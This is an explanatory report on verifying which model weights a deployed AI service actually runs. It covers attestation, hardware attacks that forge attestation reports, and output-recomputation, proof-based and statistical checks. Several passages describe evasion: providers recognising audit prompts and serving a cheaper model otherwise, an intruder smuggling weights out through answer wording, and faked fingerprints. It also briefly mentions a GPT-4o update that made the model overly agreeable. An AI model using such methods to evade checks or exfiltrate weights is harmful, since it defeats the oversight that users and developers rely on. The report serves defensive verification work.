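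A signature shows that NVIDIA wrote the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. The measurements show which version the GPU is running, so the verifier can reject the old one.

Chips often combine several measurements into one value. If m is the current value and c is the next component to load, the new value is

m′ = h(m ‖ h(c))

where h is again the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each value depends on everything loaded before it. Malicious software that loads early therefore can't erase its trace by loading the genuine software afterwards.

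### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

To run a confidential workload, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypt the virtual machine's memory and keep the host's software out of it. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts and signs its own report.

The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine then agrees on secret keys with the GPU. The data exchanged between the driver and the GPU passes through memory that the host can access, so they encrypt it and attach authentication codes. A counter that changes with every message prevents the host from replaying an old one.

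A customer can check the processor first and then the GPU. The processor's report covers the verifier inside the virtual machine, and that verifier checks the GPU. The customer can instead send both chips' reports to NVIDIA's online attestation service, which checks them together, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

Either way, the customer needs proof that the two reports come from the same running system. Genuine reports from one machine's processor and another machine's GPU would show only that both chips exist. One remedy is to include in both reports the same fresh random number and a key belonging to the running program.

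### What the measurements cover

The GPU's report contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings. In an overview, NVIDIA describes the result as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The report does not include a hash of the weights in GPU memory.

The processor's report usually covers the virtual machine's start-up software but doesn't automatically cover files that this software reads later. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measured program is a loader that can run many models, so two servers could produce identical measurements while running different weights.

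A developer can close this gap by putting the expected hash of the weights into the measured program, so that the program loads only weights matching that hash. The attestation report then covers the weights indirectly, because it identifies a program that accepts only one version of them. If the program contains the developer's public key instead, it will accept any weights the developer has signed, including an old version.

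Encryption can also show that the weights came from the developer. With authenticated encryption, a file decrypts successfully only if nobody has altered it since someone with the secret key encrypted it. A developer who uses a new key for each version can tell which version a server has decrypted. Users don't get the same assurance unless they can see which key the server used.

A hash of the program is useful only to someone who knows what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect the source code and making the build reproducible, so anyone can compile the code and get the same file. Otherwise the company that builds the program could add a hidden function. They also warn that a key server must stop accepting old versions of the program once researchers find flaws in them.

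NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, although its release notes recommend repeating it regularly. A second report could reveal that someone had restarted the GPU with different firmware. But it would not reveal a changed weight, because the start-up measurements would stay the same. The measured program would have to hash the weights again and include the new hash in the report to detect that change.

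### Designs for confidential inference

In confidential mode, the H100 blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the protected part of its memory. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about 4.2 million register locations from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (about 0.02%) did. NVIDIA has not documented what all of those registers do.

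They also found an integrity weakness in the driver, which encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves some of the accompanying data exposed, including the markers that show which command comes next. A malicious host could change these markers to reorder, repeat or skip commands. Gu and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed data. They could not determine whether CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on the GPU, fully protects its own data, because parts of CUDA are closed source.

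The H100 gives less protection to large models, which need several GPUs. A 140-gigabyte model won't fit on one of the 80-gigabyte H100s that Gu and colleagues tested. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that a confidential virtual machine can use eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation), but that data travels between them unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links.

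Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper sets out design principles and does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude. It assumes that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the TEE. The main goal is to keep the weights and users' conversations secret, and the paper treats integrity mostly as a property of the code. A developer could therefore follow the design closely and still leave users unable to tell which weights produced their responses.

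How much users can check depends on where their prompts are decrypted. If the service provider decrypts a prompt before passing it to the TEE, the provider can read or change the prompt. With end-to-end encryption, the user's software checks the attestation and then encrypts the prompt so that only the attested program can read it.

Apple uses the second arrangement in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. This makes it hard for Apple to secretly run modified software on one user's requests. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, since Apple designs both the servers and the devices that check them.

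### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who let customers run their models on the customers' own hardware. The weights stay encrypted until that hardware meets conditions the developer has signed. As Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the program that needs the decryption key first requests a single-use random number from a key server. The processor's attestation report, and the GPU's where the developer requires one, tie that number to the program's measurement and to a second key, which is used to receive the decryption key. The server releases the decryption key only if every check passes.

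OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the key server and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing the tests shows that the software follows the standard's logic, but a developer would still need to test it on the actual hardware.

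The standard mainly covers who can decrypt a model and where. It would help with integrity by preventing unapproved software from opening the weights. But as Pogorelec points out, it provides no way to detect that an attacker has stolen the key that signs a report, because a stolen key still produces a valid signature.

NVIDIA has published a similar design for running a developer's private model inside a customer's data centre. The developer keeps control of the weights, and the customer does not share its prompts.

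### Whether GPUs encrypt their own memory

Published accounts disagree about whether NVIDIA's confidential GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unprotected and that the B100, a Blackwell chip, adds encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the B200 encrypts includes only its connections and command channel.

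NVIDIA's documents settle the question for some chips.

| GPU | Memory | Encrypted in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM, inside the chip package | No, according to NVIDIA |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | HBM, inside the chip package | Probably not, since NVIDIA lists encrypted links between GPUs as new but not encrypted HBM |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Separate memory chips | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
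| Rubin | HBM, inside the chip package | Unclear |

The best evidence on Blackwell comes from release notes in which NVIDIA (2025) says that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory, but does not say the same of the B200. The difference makes sense because an attacker can reach connections to separate memory chips much more easily than connections inside a package. NVIDIA left the H100's memory unencrypted because its connections are inside the package. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the system "protects" GPU memory, which may mean that it blocks outside access without encrypting the memory.

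Encryption would not necessarily stop a bit flip from damaging the weights. In some encryption modes, a flip in the stored data changes exactly the same bit after decryption. In others, it scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which holds eight 16-bit weights. A random bfloat16 number has a one in two chance of having its top exponent bit set, which makes its magnitude at least 2 or produces an error value. The chance that this happens to at least one of eight scrambled weights is

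1 − (1/2)^8 ≈ 99.6%

Scrambling makes a carefully chosen change much harder but can make an accidental bit flip more damaging. To protect against both, the GPU must check an authentication code whenever it reads the data, as in the *SILK* design.

### Slowdown

Confidential computing now adds fairly little overhead to inference if engineers configure the software well. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same models on the same B200 server with the protection on and off.

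| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, improved software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software in an unfavourable mode | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The large penalty comes mostly from the way the processor sends work to the GPU. Each submission took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated step of text generation with 181 submissions, the time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the researchers bundled the whole step into one submission, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

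In NVIDIA's own 14 tests of a large Qwen model on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, or about 3.9% on average. Only two of the tests reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting a small loss, and Confidential.ai presumably does too, but their results are consistent with each other.

These overheads are low partly because the protection is limited. An H100 reads the weights from its memory at full speed because it neither decrypts them nor checks authentication codes. Loading is slower because the weights cross an encrypted connection from the CPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for one B200. At that rate, loading 140 gigabytes would take about 14 seconds, which matters little for a server that runs for days.

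### Chips without support and use in production

Many AI chips can't run a confidential workload in this way. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 found early in 2026 that only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that the company's TPUs did not. Based on public documents, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips also seemed to lack it. AMD's Instinct GPUs can connect securely to a confidential virtual machine but have no TEE of their own.

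This limits what a developer can promise about a model that runs on several kinds of chip. For example, Anthropic could not attest every copy of Claude in the same way unless TPUs and Trainium chips gained support.

Cloud companies offer the technology commercially. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in 2025 that Azure and Google Cloud had H100s with confidential computing in production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave and eight other providers as adopters. These reports don't show how many customers use the protection, or how many check a hash of the weights.

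### Physical attacks on the processor's memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory of servers that run confidential computing. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer. An attacker therefore has to install hardware in the server, and the researchers assumed that the attacker also controls its operating system.

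| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Products affected | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | On AMD, an altered virtual machine could pass |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Forged reports passed |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged Intel reports passed |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which could also change protected data on Intel's processors. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, could only observe memory, but that was enough to recover an attestation key.

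*TEE.fail* matters most for AI because it works on the newer memory and processors that confidential GPUs use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. With that key, they could sign a false report for any computer, including one with no protection. On AMD's processors, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. That breaks the program's secrecy, but it isn't the same as forging the processor's own report.

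The researchers then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no TEE protection. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer, and the forged processor report made the GPU and processor appear to belong to the same machine, so they did not need to extract the GPU's fused key. An operator able to do this could also serve altered weights, and a customer who checked the attestation would see nothing wrong.

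An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and argue that a hobbyist could build it. The low price matters much more when the customer distrusts the operator than it does for a well-guarded data centre, where getting to the server unobserved is the harder part. Some of the services the researchers attacked, such as BuilderNet, belong to blockchain networks that may accept servers from strangers.

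### How vendors and users responded

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

NVIDIA promises more than that in its documents. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks", including interposers on ordinary DDR memory, as a goal. But NVIDIA depends on the processor's maker to protect that memory, and TEE.fail succeeded with this kind of interposer. A customer who read only the GPU's documentation could easily overestimate how well the whole system is protected.

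In its 2024 report on weight theft, RAND recommended confidential computing for the most dangerous models, but only if the TEE resists physical attacks. It noted that GPU TEEs did not yet do so.

By 2026, some services had begun to verify where a server is located as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions, in which a user either requires proof that the hardware is in a known cloud company's data centre or accepts reports only from a list of individual processors in secure places. Both make a stolen key less useful, but they again require some trust in the cloud company, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

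Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD's processors that let someone in control of the host interfere with programs inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD released patches. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen other studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's technologies. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws by updating the firmware, and a verifier can then reject machines without the update.

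### Which attackers the technology stops

The table assumes that engineers have configured the system correctly and that the measured program checks the weights' hash when it loads them.

| Source of the change | Protection |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same GPU | Strong, because NVIDIA's confidential modes assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine |
| Intruder in the host's operating system | Strong, except for flaws in the TEE |
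| Intruder in a network card or management controller | Strong, except for flaws in the TEE |
| Intruder in the serving software | None after start-up |
| Someone who can approve the program or sign the weights | None |
| Operator with physical access to the processor's memory | Weak |
| Bit flip in GPU memory | None beyond ordinary error correction, unless the program rechecks the weights |
| Faulty arithmetic | None |

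Confidential computing helps most clearly against attacks like Eclypsium's, which come from outside the serving software. A confidential virtual machine stops the host or an attached network card from writing to its private memory, and the GPU blocks the management controller from accessing customers' data. The intruder could still shut the server down, because these systems don't guarantee availability.

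An intruder who gets into the virtual machine has a much easier task. Gu and colleagues note that such an intrusion also undermines the GPU's protection, since the virtual machine holds the keys and controls the GPU. The intruder could get in through a bug in the serving software. Attestation would correctly identify the vulnerable version, but it would not show whether anyone had exploited the bug.

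Hardware faults are outside the scope of attestation. A GPU with a flipped bit in its memory still has its fused key, runs authentic firmware and produces a valid report. The same is true of a GPU that multiplies incorrectly, like those ByteDance found. A program inside the TEE could detect the flipped bit by rehashing the weights, but it could detect the faulty arithmetic only by checking its results.

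## Checking the outputs: recomputation, proofs and statistical tests

Checking a model's answers can catch faulty arithmetic, which hashes and attestation miss. The obvious way is to send the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the two answers, but they often differ even when both copies are working correctly.

### Why honest runs differ

Serving software usually chooses tokens partly at random, so two runs can diverge within a few words. A tester can remove this source of difference by having both copies always choose the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), or by giving both the same seed, a number that determines the random choices.

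Rounding still causes differences. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In bfloat16, for example,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

because the format has no way to store 257 and rounds it down to 256. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busier. In a mixture-of-experts model, other people's requests can even affect which experts process a token.

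These differences are mostly tiny. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. Even with greedy decoding, they got 80 different answers.

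He's team also showed that software can keep the order of additions the same no matter how busy the server is. A verifier with the same chip and software could then require an exact match. But many services mix chips and software, so most checking methods have to tolerate some mismatch. The table shows what each approach requires.

| Approach | What the verifier needs | What the provider has to do |
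|---|---|---|
| Recomputing tokens | The weights, prompt, answer and usually the seed | Share the seed and sampling method |
| Comparing activations | The weights, prompt, answer and a record of activations | Save and send the record |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights, and the proof | Generate the proof |
| Spot checks of a committed calculation | The commitment and some of the values behind it | Commit to the calculation and answer challenges |
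| Statistical test | Many answers from the provider and from a trusted copy | Nothing |

### Recomputing the tokens

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the trusted copy in one pass. The verifier compares each of the provider's tokens with the one the copy would have generated after the same earlier tokens, so an early disagreement doesn't invalidate the later comparisons. Processing a finished answer this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

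The method relies on a common way of choosing tokens. The software adds random noise gᵢ, which the seed determines, to each token's score ℓᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are. The verifier calculates the same totals and measures the gap

gap = z(verifier's choice) − z(provider's choice)

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "big", 5.2 for "large" and 2.3 for "purple". If the provider's answer contains "large", the gap from "big" is only 0.1, which rounding could easily explain, whereas the gap of 3.0 for "purple" would be much more suspicious. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens match exactly, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

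Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The table shows the results for the hardest one, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 1 means the method perfectly separated honest batches of tokens from altered ones, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The scores cover only settings that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
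|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result is a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but the score falls to 0.98 when false alarms are limited to 1%. Even that rate could be a nuisance, because a company that checked 10,000 honest batches a day would get about 100 false alarms.

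The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different GPUs, which increased normal variation. When the verifier used the same GPU and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Software can matter more than the GPU. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly in Hugging Face's program instead of the usual one, the average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model in the usual program. Those averages leave out tokens that the verifier's settings would have ruled out, and the 4-bit answers contained more of these tokens. The researchers decided that the Hugging Face runs differed too much to count as normal variation and excluded them from the main results. A verifier therefore has to decide how much deviation is acceptable before the test can identify a bad provider.

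The experiments also included a fault somewhat like Anthropic's token-selection bug, in which the software picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top few candidates. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal this fault when the choice was between the top two tokens. A measure that counted only rare, large gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Once the verifier has calculated the gaps, trying several measures takes very little extra computation.

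Sharing the seed makes the check harder to fool. A simpler test measures how unlikely the answer's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. A provider that secretly used a 4-bit model could adjust the temperature until that average looked normal. In the experiments, the simpler test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the change.

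### Comparing activations

A verifier can learn little about a calculation from the tokens it produces, because a slightly wrong calculation usually produces the same token. Small errors are directly visible in the activations, so a verifier who checks those can work with much shorter answers, but the provider has to record the activations.

A full record of a model's activations would be too large to send with every answer. *TOPLOC* (Jack Min Ong and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the 128 largest activations from the last hidden layer for every 32 tokens and encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all of that layer's activations for the same 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes for Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier runs the answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks that the activations roughly match. The paper reports no false alarms and no missed changes in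 its tests of altered models, prompts and number formats.

Karvonen and colleagues report that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold for all models fails to detect changes as small as quantization. The threshold seems to be the problem, because a classifier they trained on the same kind of record did detect quantization.

Activation-DiFR multiplies the thousands of activations for each token by a random matrix to produce a short list of numbers. The provider and verifier use the same matrix and measure the distance between their lists. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 1% limit on false alarms, this method detected 4-bit weights perfectly from 4 tokens and scored 0.998 for an 8-bit KV cache from 16 tokens. Its records were 25% to 75% smaller than *TOPLOC*'s for the same accuracy.

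SVIP, a method from 2024, avoids rerunning the large model. The provider returns some internal activations from the model it ran, and a small trained network checks whether they look like those of the promised model. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TensorCommitments* that trained detectors of this kind give only statistical assurance and need retraining when the model changes.

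A matching record doesn't prove that the model wrote the answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) explains that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send the resulting activations. An intruder could do the same with a clean copy of the model to hide a false answer.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this trick gives a provider no reason to use a cheaper model, since the provider would still have to run the correct one. That seems too strong, because a model processes finished text faster than it generates text. A provider could generate answers with a cheap model, process them once with the correct model and still save money. Token-DiFR is better protected against this because it also checks how the provider chose each token.

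### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produce that answer from the user's prompt. The user can check the proof without the weights or a GPU. The provider could not feasibly produce a valid proof for an answer changed by a bit flip or a faulty chip.

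Such proofs give the strongest guarantee available, but for years they were far too slow. In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues reported that proving took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of Llama 2's size. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

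That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A provider can instead run the finished answer through the model in one pass and prove that pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares systems on this basis, and its comparison implies that zkLLM took only about half a second per token for the same 13-billion-weight model. The old figures therefore greatly overstate the time needed to prove a finished answer.

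By November 2026, two new systems were much faster: FlashProve and Solberg's Sable. Anthropic worked with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere on FlashProve, which it announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The figures below for both systems come from Solberg, except FlashProve's slowdown, which comes from Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
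|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Time compared with ordinary processing | 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of proof | About 19 megabytes | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
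| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random sampling | No | Yes |

The slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because each system uses a different baseline. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range for FlashProve, 70 to 95 times. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That is reasonable for an occasional audit or an important decision, but expensive for every message in a popular chatbot.

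By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after up to 1,024 tokens of text. At the speed in the table, proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take more than an hour of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer but uses a looser test. FlashProve also accepts answers that the provider has cut short.

Sable's proofs cover the whole answer, including the rule for when to stop. But they are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models and for auditors.

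Both systems prove the computations of an integer-only version of the model, because integer arithmetic gives exactly the same result on every machine. Converting the model to integers changes its behaviour. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the 16-bit original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. FlashProve's version chose a different top token at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. As with any other compressed model, evaluators would need to test the integer version itself.

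A proof shows that the developer's committed weights produced the answer, but not that evaluators tested those same weights. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files. For a secret model, an evaluator would have to confirm that the commitment matches the tested version.

### Proving only part of the calculation

A provider can commit to the whole calculation and prove only the parts that a verifier picks, which takes less computation. Like *AttestLLM*'s checks of random layers, this works well against a provider that uses a different model but poorly against a small edit. Llama-2-7B has 224 main weight matrices. If an attacker alters one, only that matrix's calculation is wrong, because the later layers correctly process the bad numbers they receive. If each check covers one matrix, 100 random checks would miss the edit about 64% of the time.

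*TensorCommitments* tries to improve the odds of detection by checking the layers that matter most to the output. The provider commits to its activations, and the user, who doesn't need a GPU, asks for short proofs about selected ones. For a Llama 2 model, this added 0.97% to the provider's inference time, and the user's check took 0.12% as long as the inference. Baser and colleagues report that the method resisted tailored attacks up to 48% better than the best earlier method that needed a GPU for checking.

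In exchange for this low overhead, the system gives a much weaker guarantee than a full proof. The cryptography stops a provider from changing its activations after committing to them, but the assurance that the answer is right is only statistical and depends on which parts the user checks. The system also needs a trusted party to set it up.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. The provider reveals the activations and weights along a path through the model, with evidence that they match its commitments. With Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. A full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to create and 2.4 seconds to check. The method is less suitable for secret models because the provider reveals some weights each time.

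Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is designed for secret models and works with ordinary floating-point serving, so the provider doesn't have to switch to an integer version. It proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation and accepts small rounding differences. At its default setting, it can accept an answer in which just under half the computation or half the tokens are wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work about 6.6-fold. Song chose the default to catch providers that save money by using cheaper models, and says the system doesn't guarantee catching small changes to the output. The largest complete proof with published timings covers a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

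### Tests that need only query access

Most users have no seed, activation record or proof, and can only send prompts and read the answers. A statistical test compares many answers from the provider with many from a trusted copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced the best-known version in 2024, in *Model Equality Testing*. Let x stand for answers from the trusted copy and y for answers from the provider, and let k measure how similar two answers are, based on how many positions contain the same character. The test calculates

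d = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the two sets as within each one, and d should be close to zero. The tester raises an alarm if d is larger than chance would normally produce.

For each prompt, the Rank-based Uniformity Test (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It then ranks the provider's answer among the others by the probability the trusted copy assigns it. Over many prompts, an honest provider's ranks should be spread evenly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test did not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

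The difficulty of telling quantized answers from 16-bit ones varies by model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried a simple text classifier on the data that Gao's team had released. For Llama 3 70B, it separated 4-bit answers from 16-bit ones perfectly and 8-bit answers almost perfectly. For the 8B model, it did no better than guessing. The results are rough, since a comparison that should have scored about 0.5 scored 0.37.

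Newer methods try to use fewer or more revealing queries. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprints a model from its one-token answers to trivial prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* asks models for random output, partly because ordinary prose revealed so little. A simple classifier could identify which of nine providers a prose answer came from only 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

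### What audits of providers found

*One Token Is Enough* reports that Gao's team tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically inconsistent with Meta's published weights. Chance can't explain that many, because with a 1% false-alarm rate, 31 honest services would produce at least one false alarm about 27% of the time but would almost never produce 11.

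In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each using greedy decoding, which needs no shared seed, and compared the results with those from their own 16-bit and quantized copies.

| Provider | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between the 16-bit copy and one with an 8-bit KV cache | Close to the advertised 16-bit version |
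| SiliconFlow | Close to the 8-bit copy | It advertised an 8-bit version |
| Cerebras | Larger deviation | Partly an older chat template and system prompt |
| DeepInfra | Larger deviation | Partly an older chat template and system prompt |
| Hyperbolic | Larger deviation | Not known |

Three of the five therefore deviated noticeably, but in two cases the researchers found a harmless cause for at least part of the difference. They describe a high score as evidence that a provider is running a different setup, not that its model is worse.

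Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared how the model used external tools on other companies' services with how it did on Moonshot's own. Some services reached only 61% to 72% similarity. That is a large difference for customers who build agents, but the measure was coarse and doesn't show the cause.

None of these results proves tampering. The same deviation could come from quantization, a different chat template, a software bug or an attack, and testing the answers alone usually can't distinguish these causes. To find the cause, someone has to inspect the provider's settings, software and weights. The audits do show that customers often don't get exactly the model they expect, even without an attack.

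### Rare triggers, recognized tests and closed models

A tester who can only query the model would almost certainly miss a few altered weights that affect only rare inputs, such as the targeted changes in *TFL*.

Recomputing real conversations works better, provided that the sample includes an affected one. Even then, the evidence may be only a few words. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about one token in 100,000 had a gap above 2.4 when an honest run used the same setup as the verifier, and above 9.1 when it used a different GPU. A single false name could therefore stand out on matching hardware but look like noise on different hardware. Verifiers also often cap extreme gaps to help detect quantization, but the cap would hide much of the evidence of one badly wrong word.

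A provider might also recognize the tests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the correct model for greedy requests, which auditors like because they need no seed, and a cheaper model for everything else. Repeated or unusual prompts could also reveal an auditor. A safer method is for the customer to supply seeds with ordinary requests, and for the auditor to choose which requests to check only after the provider has answered them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, a 2026 paper, warns that services could also fake the fingerprints that some tests look for.

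Closed models are the hardest to check because outsiders have no trusted copy. They can compare a model's current answers with earlier ones, but a change could come from tampering or an authorized update. Song adds that customers often can't see the full input either, since the provider may add hidden instructions and keep the model's reasoning private.

The developer can run the checks itself. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate, isolated server that recomputes answers from the main system. They designed it to catch an intruder who smuggles out the weights by hiding them in the wording of answers, and estimate that it would slow such a theft at least 200-fold for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The server would also flag many bugs and altered answers. The server needs a clean copy of the weights that the intruder can't reach, and customers would still have to trust the developer to report the results.

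## What a pre-deployment evaluation shows about a model in service

Suppose evaluators test a model and find that it reliably refuses to help people build weapons. A month later, someone uses a chatbot labeled with that model's name. The test results apply to the chatbot only if several assumptions are true.

| Premise | How it can fail | Check that could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The server holds the same weights | An intruder edits them in memory, as in Eclypsium's demonstration | Rehashing the weights in memory |
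| It stores them at the same precision | The provider quantizes the model after the tests, which can weaken refusals | Testing the quantized version |
| It runs the same code with the same settings | A bug makes the server choose the wrong tokens | Recomputing a sample of answers |
| It uses the same instructions and filters | An employee rewrites the system prompt | Comparing them with a signed record |
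| Nothing has changed since the tests | The provider points the model's name at a newer version | Repeating the checks above |

When the premise fails, the old results no longer show how the chatbot behaves, so someone has to test it again or find another reason to trust it. The chatbot may still be safe, since many updates are harmless and some make a model safer.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, divide a safety claim into two parts. One is that the tested system had a certain property, and the other is that people who later use the same name reach that system. Let r(i; c) be the system that the name i leads to in context c, which could be a date, a region or a type of account. The name is stable if

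r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is one fixed system and C is the set of contexts in which people rely on the claim. If the name isn't stable, Ristea and Mavroudis call the claim "unbound". It may still be true of some system, but nobody can tell which one.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

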